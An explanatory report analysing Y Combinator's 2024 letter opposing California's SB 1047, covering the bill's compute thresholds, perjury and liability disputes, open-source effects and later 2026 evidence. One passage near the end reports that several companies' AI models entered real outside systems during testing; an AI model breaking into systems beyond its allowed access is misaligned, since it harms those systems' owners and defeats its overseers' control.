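# Y Combinator's 2024 letter against California's SB 1047 and its turn to AI lobbying

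## The bill and the letter in June 2024

Y Combinator (YC) is a San Francisco startup accelerator that gives very young companies money and advice in exchange for a small stake. It started in 2005, takes on hundreds of companies a year, and was an early investor in Airbnb, Dropbox and DoorDash. In June 2024, YC and more than 140 founders of AI startups published a letter opposing Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*, the newsletter item that first reported the letter on 21 June, described it as YC's first public statement on the bill. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. YC has continued to lobby on AI since then.

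The bill's full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most advanced systems. Its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator whose San Francisco district includes YC. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they worked on it with Wiener. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, a nonprofit that organizes young people against harms from AI.

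### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists ten amendments to SB 1047 between March and August 2024, so a claim about the bill can be true of one version and false of the next. When YC published its letter, the current version was the one the Assembly's privacy committee had agreed to on 18 June. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) contains a staff summary of that text. The staff clearly favored the bill and called its requirements "not onerous", but they also examined its provisions one by one and acknowledged doubts about some of them.

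The duties applied only to a "covered model", which a developer could create in two ways. One was to train a new model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP, the usual measure of how much computing goes into a model) at a cost above $100 million. The committee estimated that the most advanced models of the day had taken about a tenth of that much computing. The developer estimated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began. Cheaper computing would not have made small firms subject to the duties this way, because a model trained with that many operations for $40 million would still have fallen below the cost threshold. From 2027 a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could change the computing threshold, but only the legislature could change the cost threshold.

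The other way was to fine-tune an already covered model (train it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The committee's summary includes no separate cost test for this case. Whoever did that much fine-tuning became the developer of a new covered model and took over responsibility for it. Anyone who did less produced a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer still had duties.

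The committee's staff were uneasy about this threshold, which left the original developer responsible for a model that someone else had altered using up to nearly a third as much computing as the original training. They wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of words), while OpenAI advised that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth as many. The committee responded by letting the Frontier Model Division revise this threshold too, again from 2027.

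What all of this was meant to prevent was "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of the following:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a model acting autonomously in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it;
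- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The last item in the definition is much looser than the others and best supports the claim that the bill was vague.

A developer's obligations began before training. The developer had to protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model itself and every derivative the developer still controlled. Opponents called this a kill switch. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, name senior staff responsible for it, review it every year and send a copy to the Frontier Model Division. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and specify the tests that would support that assurance and the conditions that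 would trigger a shutdown.

Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm and put safeguards in place. From 2028, the developer would also need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not use the model commercially or publicly, or release it for others to do so. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the prohibition did not mention private or not-for-profit use, so its effect on companies that kept a model in-house was unclear.

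A developer had to certify compliance to the Division each year, under penalty of perjury, for as long as its model stayed in use. It also had 72 hours to report any safety incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or the model acting on its own rather than at a user's request.

California's Attorney General would enforce the bill and could ask a court for an injunction, damages on behalf of people harmed, or an order to shut down or delete the model. According to the committee's summary, these remedies were available only in cases of actual harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. If the only non-labor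 cost were $100 million in computing, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one.

The bill also applied to some companies that did not develop models. Those renting out very large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model. The bill would also have protected employees who reported violations to the Attorney General, and required the state to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and startups. It did not require a license to train or release a model, or ban models above a given size.

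### The bill's path to the Assembly

Wiener released an outline in September 2023 to collect comments. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, his 1 July public reply to the letter, Wiener (2024) says YC was among the very first organizations he approached. He introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, with Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern as coauthors. The Senate approved it by 32 votes to 1, on 21 May according to Anjney Midha (2024) in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, a question-and-answer piece for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), another leading opponent.

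Organized resistance to the bill came late. Politico reported that the bill passed the Senate without major trouble and that online hostility surged only afterwards. The trade group Chamber of Progress started a petition against the bill in the same week as YC's letter. The bill's backers had a David Binder Research poll showing 77 percent support among likely voters, but it is weak evidence because the Center for AI Safety, an interested party, commissioned it and few voters had heard of the bill.

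Wiener made concessions on 5 June. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes a clarification that the shutdown duty did not cover models available under a license open to anyone, which is how developers usually release open-source models (in this debate, models whose weights anyone may download, run and modify). On 18 June, the privacy committee approved the bill 8 to 0, on condition of a longer list of changes. These changes removed the limited duty exemption, put the Frontier Model Division under a five-member board with a seat for the open-source community, gave the Division its power to update the thresholds, and added the outside audits. Wiener also promised the committee further work on the enforcement and whistleblower sections. The amended text went on the record on 20 June, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, and the bill moved to the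 Assembly Judiciary Committee.

### The letter

YC published the letter the next day, after the committee had amended the bill, and its drafters appear to have been responding to the amendments. YC's head of public policy, Luther Lowe, told Politico that the letter had come together in under 48 hours, which means work on it began after the hearing. The signatories also thanked legislators for the amendments made so far but wrote that their "core concerns" remained, as reported in ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. ITPro's account of their objections does not include the limited duty exemption. Another coalition objected first to that provision in its own letter, reproduced in Geek News Central's *‘Little Tech’ Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento* (2024), arguing that it forced developers to guarantee a model's safety before training had begun.

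Parts of YC's letter fit the bill's earlier text better than the amended version. The founders objected that a fixed computing threshold would become outdated, but three days earlier the committee had agreed to a way of updating it. They also objected to the kill switch after two rounds of changes meant to spare open-source developers. They may have thought these changes inadequate. It is still fair to judge the letter against the amended bill, which was before the Assembly when they published.

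Accounts differ on who the letter was addressed to. Politico names two recipients, Ash Kalra, chair of the Judiciary Committee, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the privacy committee. Geek News Central also lists Wiener. Politico had the story first and is the stronger source, but a short news item could easily have left out a third name, so the point remains unsettled. Kalra was the most important recipient that week because the bill now needed his committee's approval, which it received on 2 July by 9 votes to 1.

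Sources also differ on the number of signatories. Politico reported "more than 140 AI startup founders", and ITPro reported over 140 companies. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024), citing Politico, gave roughly 140 startups. Two months later, The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) gave more than 130 founders. These figures are easy to reconcile if most companies supplied one founder each, and the difference does not affect the dispute.

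ITPro sets out the founders' case under four heads:

1. Responsibility for misuse of a model belongs to the people who misuse it, and the bill would instead burden developers with liability.
2. The 10^26 threshold could soon be arbitrary, and because companies elsewhere would escape the rules, developers would have a reason to leave California.
3. The kill switch could amount to a "de facto ban on open-source AI development".
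4. The bill's terms were so vague that judges could read them however they liked.

The letter also warned, as Politico reported, that the perjury penalty attached to the annual certification could send developers to jail.

Instead of the bill, the signatories wanted "a more balanced approach" that protected society while being, in the words Silicon Republic quotes, "not more burdensome than other technologies have previously enjoyed". How strict that standard is depends on the technology chosen for comparison. Software companies have mostly been free to release what they like, while makers of drugs and aircraft have to satisfy a regulator first, which is more than SB 1047 would have required of anyone. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice made the opposite comparison, telling The Markup that the bill would hold AI firms to the standards that nearly all other American products already meet.

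The founders' proposal also contained only general principles. In his reply, Wiener complained that nine months after the outline he was still waiting for detailed suggestions from YC, and that neither YC nor a16z had offered another way to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. YC did not have to draft a better bill to oppose this one, but it had been invited to comment from the start, and its call for balance gave the committee chairs no wording to adopt.

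ITPro mentions signatories in fields such as healthcare and finance, and Politico reports that about half of the companies YC supported were by then AI-related. Such companies were very unlikely to train a covered model. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had reached 10^26 operations, and a new startup cannot spend anywhere near $100 million on one training run. Fine-tuning was no more feasible for them. It required an existing covered model and 3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $30 million if 10^26 operations cost $100 million.

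YC hardly disputed this. Lowe presented the letter as representing "Little Tech", meaning startups rather than the largest technology companies, and the founders' most plausible stake in the bill was as customers. The Markup noted that many startups build on open-source software because it is free to use and adapt. Opponents feared that the few companies able to train the largest models would stop releasing them openly if they were held responsible for what other people did with them. That could hurt even founders with no prospect of spending $100 million on training.

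## Whether developers could be jailed or sued

Scott Wiener replied to YC's letter on 1 July, ten days after it appeared, addressing the leaders of both YC and a16z. He complained that neither firm had sent him detailed proposals and accused them of "highly inflammatory distortions". a16z responded on 2 August with *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a longer, footnoted letter that argued the legal points more closely than YC's founders had.

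The exchange conflated three questions that have different answers: whether a developer could commit a crime under the bill, whether it could owe money under the bill, and whether it should be held responsible at all for what other people do with its model.

### Perjury

The founders wrote that the perjury penalty meant developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". According to Silicon Republic, they also called this a standard of product liability that no other product had to meet. They put the argument in one sentence, but it needs several steps:

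1. A developer must certify, under penalty of perjury, that it complies with the bill.
2. The certification must describe the critical harms its model could reasonably cause.
3. Developers often cannot predict everything people will do with a model.
4. Some certifications will therefore turn out to be wrong.
5. Signing a certification that turns out to be wrong is perjury, and perjury can mean jail.

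Much of what the founders said was true, and their conclusion would follow if all of it were. The June text, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in full, required the developer to certify within 30 days of first releasing a covered model and every year after that. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual certification, which had to cover the harms the model might reasonably cause or enable, the risk that the developer's safety protocol would fail to prevent them, and how the officer had checked compliance. So the person at risk was a senior executive of a company with a covered model, not software developers in general.

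The last step of the argument fails because a wrong certification is not in itself perjury. Wiener replied that perjury takes a knowingly false statement, as it does on a tax return or a driver's license application, and that good-faith mistakes and incorrect predictions about a model do not count. Section 118 of the California Penal Code supports him, since it applies only when a person willfully states as true something material that the person knows to be false. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reached the same conclusion about YC's claim and added that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and convict even more rarely, since intent is hard to prove. Even a16z conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" on the need for purposeful conduct. a16z had been more careful than YC from the start. Its earlier question-and-answer piece with Anjney Midha tied the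 danger of jail to "misrepresenting a model's capabilities", which is much closer to the law.

The critics had a better argument, based on how little anyone knows about the risks. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2024) asked how a team could declare under penalty of perjury what harms its model might cause when leading researchers were unsure themselves. The bill also required protections "appropriate in light of the risks", and Ng pointed out that experts did not agree on what would be appropriate. a16z similarly argued that the officer who signs would have to judge which risks to include and how to describe them.

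Section 125 of the Penal Code makes this argument stronger than Wiener allowed when he described perjury as "an intentional lie". It treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement the person knows to be false. An executive who swore flatly that a model posed no unreasonable risk, without knowing whether it did, might therefore have been in legal trouble even if most people would not call the statement a lie.

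But an officer could avoid violating section 125 by qualifying the statement, and the certification allowed for that. It required the officer to assess the risk that the safeguards would be insufficient, which called for an honest account of what the company had tested and what it could not rule out. The bill also defined "reasonable assurance", the level of confidence the safety protocol had to provide, as something short of full or practical certainty. And when experts disagree about what compliance means, it is harder for a prosecutor to prove that someone knew a claim of compliance was false. Ng partly accepted this, suggesting that a developer could rely on expert advice to show that it had no intent to lie.

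a16z went further and wrote that officers could face criminal liability for omitting "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood". That does not fit a16z's own account of the law. It corrected Wiener by saying that the legal standard was "willfulness" and not intent, but its definition of willfulness still included knowledge of the facts.

Its more persuasive objection was that companies afraid of a perjury charge would take legal advice, and their lawyers would tell them to list every risk they could think of. The certifications would then be less informative to the state, as a16z said had happened with financial disclosures, and the firms with the fewest lawyers would find the work hardest. Wiener's account of perjury does not answer this objection, which applies even if nobody goes to jail.

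The bill did create some criminal exposure. The summary in the California Legislature's 5 June text describes the bill as "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury", and Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* notes that perjury carries up to four years in prison. From the New World's *Block SB 1047* quotes a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate that the wider perjury law would cost counties "hundreds of thousands of dollars" in incarceration. Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047* also reports that the committee listed incarceration among the bill's main costs. The figure looks more like a budget allowance than a forecast, because few companies were likely to have a covered model and perjury convictions are rare. It is still good evidence that the state took prison seriously as a possible consequence of lying, though it doesn't show whether an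 honest mistake would count as a lie.

Wiener dropped the perjury penalty in amendments of 15 August. Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The certifications became "statements of compliance", which developers would send to the Attorney General. Existing law on false documents would apply to these statements, and the bill would create no new criminal liability.

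Removing the penalty for lying was a real concession to the opponents, but it does not make YC's description of the June text correct. Wiener could drop the penalty and still hold that it had only ever applied to liars, though dropping it suggests he thought it was not worth the opposition it caused. Brookings doubted that the removal would make much difference, because such convictions are rare.

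Wiener made a more substantive concession when he replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Reasonable care is the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation, and it is the most common standard in injury lawsuits. Calvin presented the change as an acknowledgment that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm, which was close to what Ng and the founders had been arguing. Brookings thought the old standard probably demanded more safety work, but the new one had hundreds of years of precedent, so developers would face a somewhat lower standard and have a better idea of what it required. Some opponents had helped bring about the change by misreading the old standard as requiring proof that no possible use could cause a catastrophe.

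### Civil liability

The founders also objected that the bill would hold developers liable for "unintended misuse" and so discourage investment in AI research. Wiener answered that developers of every size were already liable. Under tort law, which covers injuries and other civil wrongs, anyone harmed by a model can sue its developer in California and in most if not all other states. Only the Attorney General could sue under SB 1047, and only over covered models. Wiener called the new liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow" than the existing liability.

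The bill's civil liability was narrower than existing liability, but it added to it. The bill expressly left all existing duties and remedies in place, so a company with a covered model would have faced suits by the Attorney General as well as private lawsuits. a16z was right that this was new civil liability, though Wiener was right that a startup without a covered model would not have acquired any.

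Wiener also misdescribed when the Attorney General could act. He wrote that a suit was possible only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The 5 June text contains no such rule, and the privacy committee had left changes to the enforcement section for later. A court could issue an injunction or order a developer to delete a model only after harm had occurred or when there was an imminent threat to public safety, but an injury to one person or a theft counted as harm. The committee's staff thought this condition also applied to damages and shutdown orders. The text did not apply it to the civil penalty, so the Attorney General could have sought that penalty from a developer that skipped its safety assessment even if no harm had occurred. Brookings likewise wrote that, until the August amendments, suits over negligent safety practices were possible before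 any harm occurred.

The bill capped penalties at 10% of the market price of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for a later one. (The committee's summary bases the caps on all development costs except labor, which is the wording the 5 June amendments replaced.) The developer of a model trained with $100 million of computing could have paid up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a second, or $40 million in total. With $1 billion of computing, each limit would have been ten times as high.

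These sums are large, but small compared with the harm the bill was meant to prevent. Where the bill defined critical harm by a dollar figure, the minimum was $500 million, fifty times the maximum first penalty in the $100 million example. After a catastrophe, the developer's main worry would have been damages. The 5 June text let courts award damages, including punitive damages, to the people harmed, and set no limit on the amount. It barred damages for violations before July 2025 and civil penalties for violations before 2026.

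a16z argued that Wiener had overstated how exposed developers were under existing law. Most software comes with a contract between developer and user, and California courts generally will not let one party to a contract sue the other for negligence over purely financial losses. That is a fair point about a business whose AI tool gives it bad figures. It is much weaker for the harms in SB 1047, because people killed in an attack, or whose property is destroyed, have suffered more than a financial loss and mostly have no contract with the developer.

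A more practical worry, raised by a16z, was that startups could suddenly lose access to a model they had built products on if the Attorney General won an order shutting it down. The startups would not have been liable for anything, but they could have lost their business because of a case they were not a party to. This was probably the most direct way the enforcement section could have hurt the kind of company that signed YC's letter.

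Ng mainly feared that a team might take safeguards it sincerely thought reasonable, and that a few years later "some aggressive prosecutor" might persuade a jury that they were not. Ng raised this alongside the perjury penalty, but perjury depends on what the signer knew when signing, not on whether a jury later finds the safeguards unreasonable. SB 1047 did not create the problem of hindsight, since juries in ordinary injury cases already judge whether past conduct was reasonable. To limit the problem, the June text required the new Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions that took account of how rigorous the developer's safety protocol was, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how carefully the developer had investigated the risks given the state of the art. The Judicial Council did not have to adopt the draft, however, so courts would have been free to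 ignore it. In August, Wiener added similar factors to the bill itself.

The August amendments also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. They removed shutdown and deletion from the named remedies, although a court could still grant an injunction. The percentages stayed the same, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2024). Brookings reports that the AI company Anthropic had asked for the limit on suits before harm and judged that it significantly weakened the bill. The liability Wiener described to YC in July was thus closer to the bill the legislature passed in August than to the July text.

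### Responsibility for misuse

The founders' legal objections rested on a moral belief that the blame for misuse should fall on "those who abuse these tools" and not on the companies that build them. The California Chamber of Commerce likewise argued that the user who intended the harm should be liable, because a developer cannot foresee or block every harmful use.

Chamber of Progress gave the example of a criminal who asks a model to write an ordinary email, then adds his own malicious code and sends it. The request wouldn't reveal the email's purpose, and even close surveillance of users might not expose it. The group argued that investigating the developer would be like prosecuting Ford because bank robbers drove a Mustang.

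The comparison fits the email but works less well as a general rule, because Ford is liable for some of what happens when other people use its cars. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld damages against Ford after another car struck a Pinto from behind and the Pinto caught fire. Ford had not caused the collision, but it had designed the fuel tank. Since 1963, California courts have held makers liable for injuries from defective products without proof of carelessness. That standard is stricter than reasonable care, though whether software counts as a product is disputed. Courts are more reluctant to hold a manufacturer liable for someone else's deliberate crime, but the criminal's guilt does not automatically clear everyone else. Courts can consider whether the crime was foreseeable and whether the manufacturer could have made it harder to commit.

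SB 1047 took the same approach. The abuser would still have faced the existing laws against biological weapons and cyberattacks that a16z cited as a reason the bill was unnecessary. The bill added a duty on the developer to look for such dangers beforehand and take reasonable precautions. Punishing the abuser is not enough on its own when the harm is this large, because someone who causes $500 million of damage will almost never be able to pay for it, and a prison sentence cannot bring back anyone who was killed.

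The founders had a stronger case against the June wording, which covered harms a model "caused or enabled". Read broadly, "enabled" could include a developer whose model wrote one harmless email used in a very destructive cyberattack. The bill already excluded harms from publicly accessible information, but a newly written email does not clearly fall under that exclusion. In August, Wiener narrowed the wording to harms the developer had caused or "materially enabled". As Calvin explained it, a developer would not be responsible if the criminal could have done the same thing just as easily without its model. That resolves the email example, and also the Mustang example, since any fast car would have worked.

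The founders' principle does not cover cases where no one abused the model, but the bill's definition of critical harm also included harm by models acting on their own. The privacy committee's staff gave the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree. They worried that an earlier exemption, for harms that would have been about as easy to cause without the model, might let the robot's maker escape liability because a person could have picked up a knife. In 2026, Anthropic (in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*), Meta (in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*) and Google (in The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*) confirmed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. If a model does serious damage in that way, the obvious candidates for responsibility are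 its developer and whoever was running it, which are the same company during a developer's own test.

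## Who would be covered and what would happen to open-source AI

### Startups and ordinary software

The founders warned that courts "could easily interpret SB 1047 to apply to even pedestrian software". They thought that a "frontier model" might include Google's search algorithm or any social network's recommendation algorithm. Wiener answered that the bill did not use the term. It did appear in the name of the Frontier Model Division, which the bill created, but it did not determine who had duties. That depended on whether a company had made a covered model.

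The bill's broad definition of artificial intelligence made almost no difference in practice, because a company had duties only if its model also passed the thresholds for computing and, for a newly trained model, cost. The definition included any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments", and a16z complained that the bill left words such as "outputs" and "influence" undefined. A smart thermostat might well have fit the definition. A recommendation algorithm would have passed the thresholds only if its owner had spent over $100 million on computing to train it.

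Whether a startup had duties under the bill depended on what it had done to a model. For example, a company might build a legal research app on someone else's covered model by adding its own instructions, documents and search tools. The June text treated added tools and software as modifications, so it called the result a covered model derivative. But the duties fell on the "developer", meaning whoever had trained the model or fine-tuned it enough to create a new one. The app company had done neither, so it would not have had to write a safety protocol or certify anything.

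An earlier version of the bill had made this explicit by listing application developers among those who were not "developers". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection deleted the whole list because it also exempted computing clusters, and its staff worried that OpenAI could escape the bill by buying one. The deletion left app companies no worse off, but founders could no longer find an explicit exemption in the bill. a16z read the new text as applying to anyone who modified a covered model in any way, since derivatives had no minimum size. This misread the purpose of the derivatives category, which was to identify the copies for which the original developer was still responsible.

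A startup that downloaded a covered open-source model and fine-tuned it with 10^24 operations would have had no duties under SB 1047. That is a thirtieth of the bill's 3 × 10^25 threshold for fine-tuning, and would cost about $1 million if 10^26 operations cost $100 million. The company that released the model would have remained responsible for the startup's version.

A lab that trained a new model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $150 million, on the other hand, would have had every duty in the bill. The bill had no exemption for small companies, so a two-year-old startup would have had the same duties as Google. a16z claimed that even early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above $100 million, but its evidence was that several had raised more than that from investors. Investors' money also pays for salaries, failed experiments and smaller models, while the threshold applied to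 the computing for a single model. Still, Wiener's statement that the bill did not apply to startups was too strong, since a few very well-funded ones could have exceeded the threshold.

a16z also pointed to three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations as a sign of how fast the bill's coverage would grow: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's open-source Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. But that threshold was for fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The three companies had trained these models from scratch with fewer than 10^26 operations, so none of them was a covered model.

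But a16z had found a real flaw in how the bill treated the cost of fine-tuning. Wiener had told YC that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but the June text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. If the price of computing fell to a tenth of its 2024 level, fine-tuning a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $3 million, and whoever did it would take on all the duties of a covered model's developer. A company that spent $15 million training a model from scratch with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would have none of these duties.

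The Frontier Model Division could also have made the problem worse by using its power to lower the fine-tuning threshold. The privacy committee had required any change to reflect the scientific literature and accepted standards, and to target the models posing the greatest risk, so a16z was wrong to say the bill put no limits on this power. But none of these conditions gave small companies special protection.

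In August, Wiener added a $10 million floor, so that fine-tuning created a new covered model only if it exceeded both the computing threshold and that cost. The floor changed nothing at 2024 prices, because the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations already cost about $30 million to reach. It would have begun to matter once computing became two-thirds cheaper. Even if the state had lowered the computing threshold, fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million would not have created a new covered model. Very few young companies can spend $10 million on computing to adapt one model, so the change removed most of the founders' remaining worry about being covered themselves.

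### Whether 10^26 was the right number

The founders also doubted that a count of operations would reflect the capabilities or risks of future models. Wiener treated this objection more respectfully than their others, writing that he could understand the concern. He argued that the threshold exempted models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. Developers had tested the models already on the market for highly hazardous capabilities, and all of those models fell below the threshold. The threshold matched the one in President Biden's executive order on AI, and the state would be able to revise it.

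a16z worried that a fixed computing threshold would cover too much, and compared it with US export controls from the 1990s, which restricted sales of "supercomputers" no more powerful than today's phones. It cited an estimate that the computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the successor to a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would exceed 10^26 in less than a year. a16z called it "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover a large number of startups.

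The privacy committee's staff thought the computing threshold might prove too low or too high. They wrote that in five years, models of this size might be harmless compared with others trained with a thousand times as much computing. But better data and designs might also make a model trained with 10^25 operations capable of critical harm, and the European Union had already set a comparable threshold at that level.

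By the end of 2026, there was evidence for the second possibility. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the trend in how well the company's models predict text in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms and not just from more computing, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. He said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss quite capable models. Anthropic had called that number a starting point when it supported SB 53, a lighter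 California law that took effect in January 2026, but since June 2026 it had recommended 10^25 for large developers.

The disclosure comes from only one company and covers only "most" of its models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that the totals include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts, so Anthropic did not get below 10^26 by leaving that stage out. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, might still have used more. If so, SB 1047 would have covered the models it was mainly meant to regulate but missed many that were slightly less capable.

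The founders were right to doubt the measure, but the 2026 evidence does not support the fear that it would cover too much. If a leading developer could keep most of its models below 10^26 operations, many startups seem unlikely to have exceeded that threshold.

The power to revise the computing threshold would also have helped less than Wiener implied, because the $100 million cost threshold would have stayed in place. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, a model trained with half as many would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill, whatever computing threshold the state set. The privacy committee's staff had recognized that falling prices might make a new law necessary. Wiener had added the cost threshold to protect startups, but in 2026 it would probably have protected Anthropic too.

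### Whether companies would leave California

The founders thought the bill would create a "massive incentive" to move innovation out of California. They added, in a passage quoted by Geek News Central, that it could "gravely harm" the state's ability to keep its AI talent. Google told legislators that the bill would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI, according to The Markup.

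Wiener replied that moving would not help, because the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters, just as the state's privacy law does. To avoid the bill, a lab would have to stop doing business in the world's fifth-largest economy.

a16z objected that the bill did not contain this rule, and it was right about the wording. The June text defined a developer by what it had trained and did not mention doing business in California. Since courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders, a16z argued, a developer could avoid the duties by leaving. Yet the same letter argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it burdened commerce between states too heavily. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, but a law that a company could escape by moving to Texas would not be much of a burden on Texas.

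A court might well have treated some of the bill's duties differently from others. California would have had trouble dictating how a company in Texas trains a model. It could more easily have regulated the sale of access to that model in California, because the sale takes place there, and the bill prohibited making a covered model available if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company that moved but kept its Californian customers would therefore have taken a considerable legal risk. Wiener could have removed the doubt by writing his rule into the bill.

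Both sides also appealed to history. Wiener recalled that people had predicted an exodus after earlier California regulations, and had declared Miami and Austin the new centers of technology shortly before San Francisco recovered. a16z answered that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023, and that Tesla and HP had moved their headquarters to Texas. Neither argument separates the effect of regulation from the effects of housing costs, taxes or the business cycle.

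a16z's most relevant example was that Apple and Meta had recently withheld AI products from the European Union because of its rules. This does show that companies sometimes abandon a large market. But both companies are based in California, so it also shows that a law can affect companies far away through their customers, which was Wiener's point. The more realistic danger for California was that some developers would not offer their best models there, rather than that they would move their offices.

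SB 53 is only a weak test of the prediction. After the law's first months, Anthropic, one of the companies it was written for, recommended lowering its threshold, which IT之家 reports would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation. A company being driven out by regulation would not do that, but Anthropic had supported SB 53 all along and is a poor guide to companies that had not. The law is also lighter than SB 1047 and less than a year old. Companies can take longer than that to plan a move, and a founder who decides to start up in another state would not be counted as a departure.

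### Whether the bill would have banned open-source AI

The founders' claim of a "de facto ban" on open-source AI rested on two duties, to be able to carry out a full shutdown and to evaluate safety. If a developer had to be able to shut down every copy of its model, it could never release the weights, because it cannot turn off copies on other people's computers.

The June text did not require that, because it excluded derivatives outside the developer's control. a16z argued that this exclusion applied only to derivatives, so a developer would still need to be able to stop every unmodified copy. But the privacy committee's text defined "covered model derivative" to include an unmodified copy, so a model that someone had downloaded was a derivative outside the developer's control, and the duty did not apply to it.

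a16z also feared that developers would have to build the switch into the model, where hackers could find and use it like a backdoor in encryption. The committee's amendments dealt with this too, by allowing a developer to put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trains or runs a model. Being able to switch off its own machines would do. On the kill switch, then, the founders were wrong about the text in front of the Assembly, although the wording it had replaced three days earlier was hard to follow. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained about exactly that.

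The safety evaluation was a much more serious problem for open-source developers than the shutdown duty, but Wiener's reply did not address it. He quoted the founders' objection to both duties, then discussed only the shutdown and the new bodies that would give the open-source community a voice. a16z noted that these bodies offered no protection. An advisory committee could suggest tax credits, which the legislature would have to pass separately, and could issue guidelines that a court might use against an open-source developer.

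The bill would have required developers to put safeguards in place before releasing a model and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk. Under both rules, developers would also have had to consider derivatives of the model, including copies from which someone had removed the safeguards.

To meet such a duty, a company that keeps its weights private can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious customers, close their accounts and fix weaknesses as it finds them. A company can do none of this once it has published the weights. *Blenders Versus Bombs*, an essay published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, said there is no known defense against fine-tuning that removes a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The essay compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a weapon. Nobody can build a motor that works only in blenders,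 so the essay argued that the law should regulate what people make with the technology.

An open-source developer would therefore have had to judge its model as if it had no safeguards, and to consider what others might add to it. Suppose someone spent $20 million fine-tuning a released model on virus research, using 2 × 10^25 operations. The dangerous skill might come almost entirely from that work, but the original developer would have remained responsible for the result because the fine-tuning was below the computing threshold. Cases like this had made the privacy committee's staff uneasy. Wiener's $10 million floor protected the fine-tuner but not the original developer.

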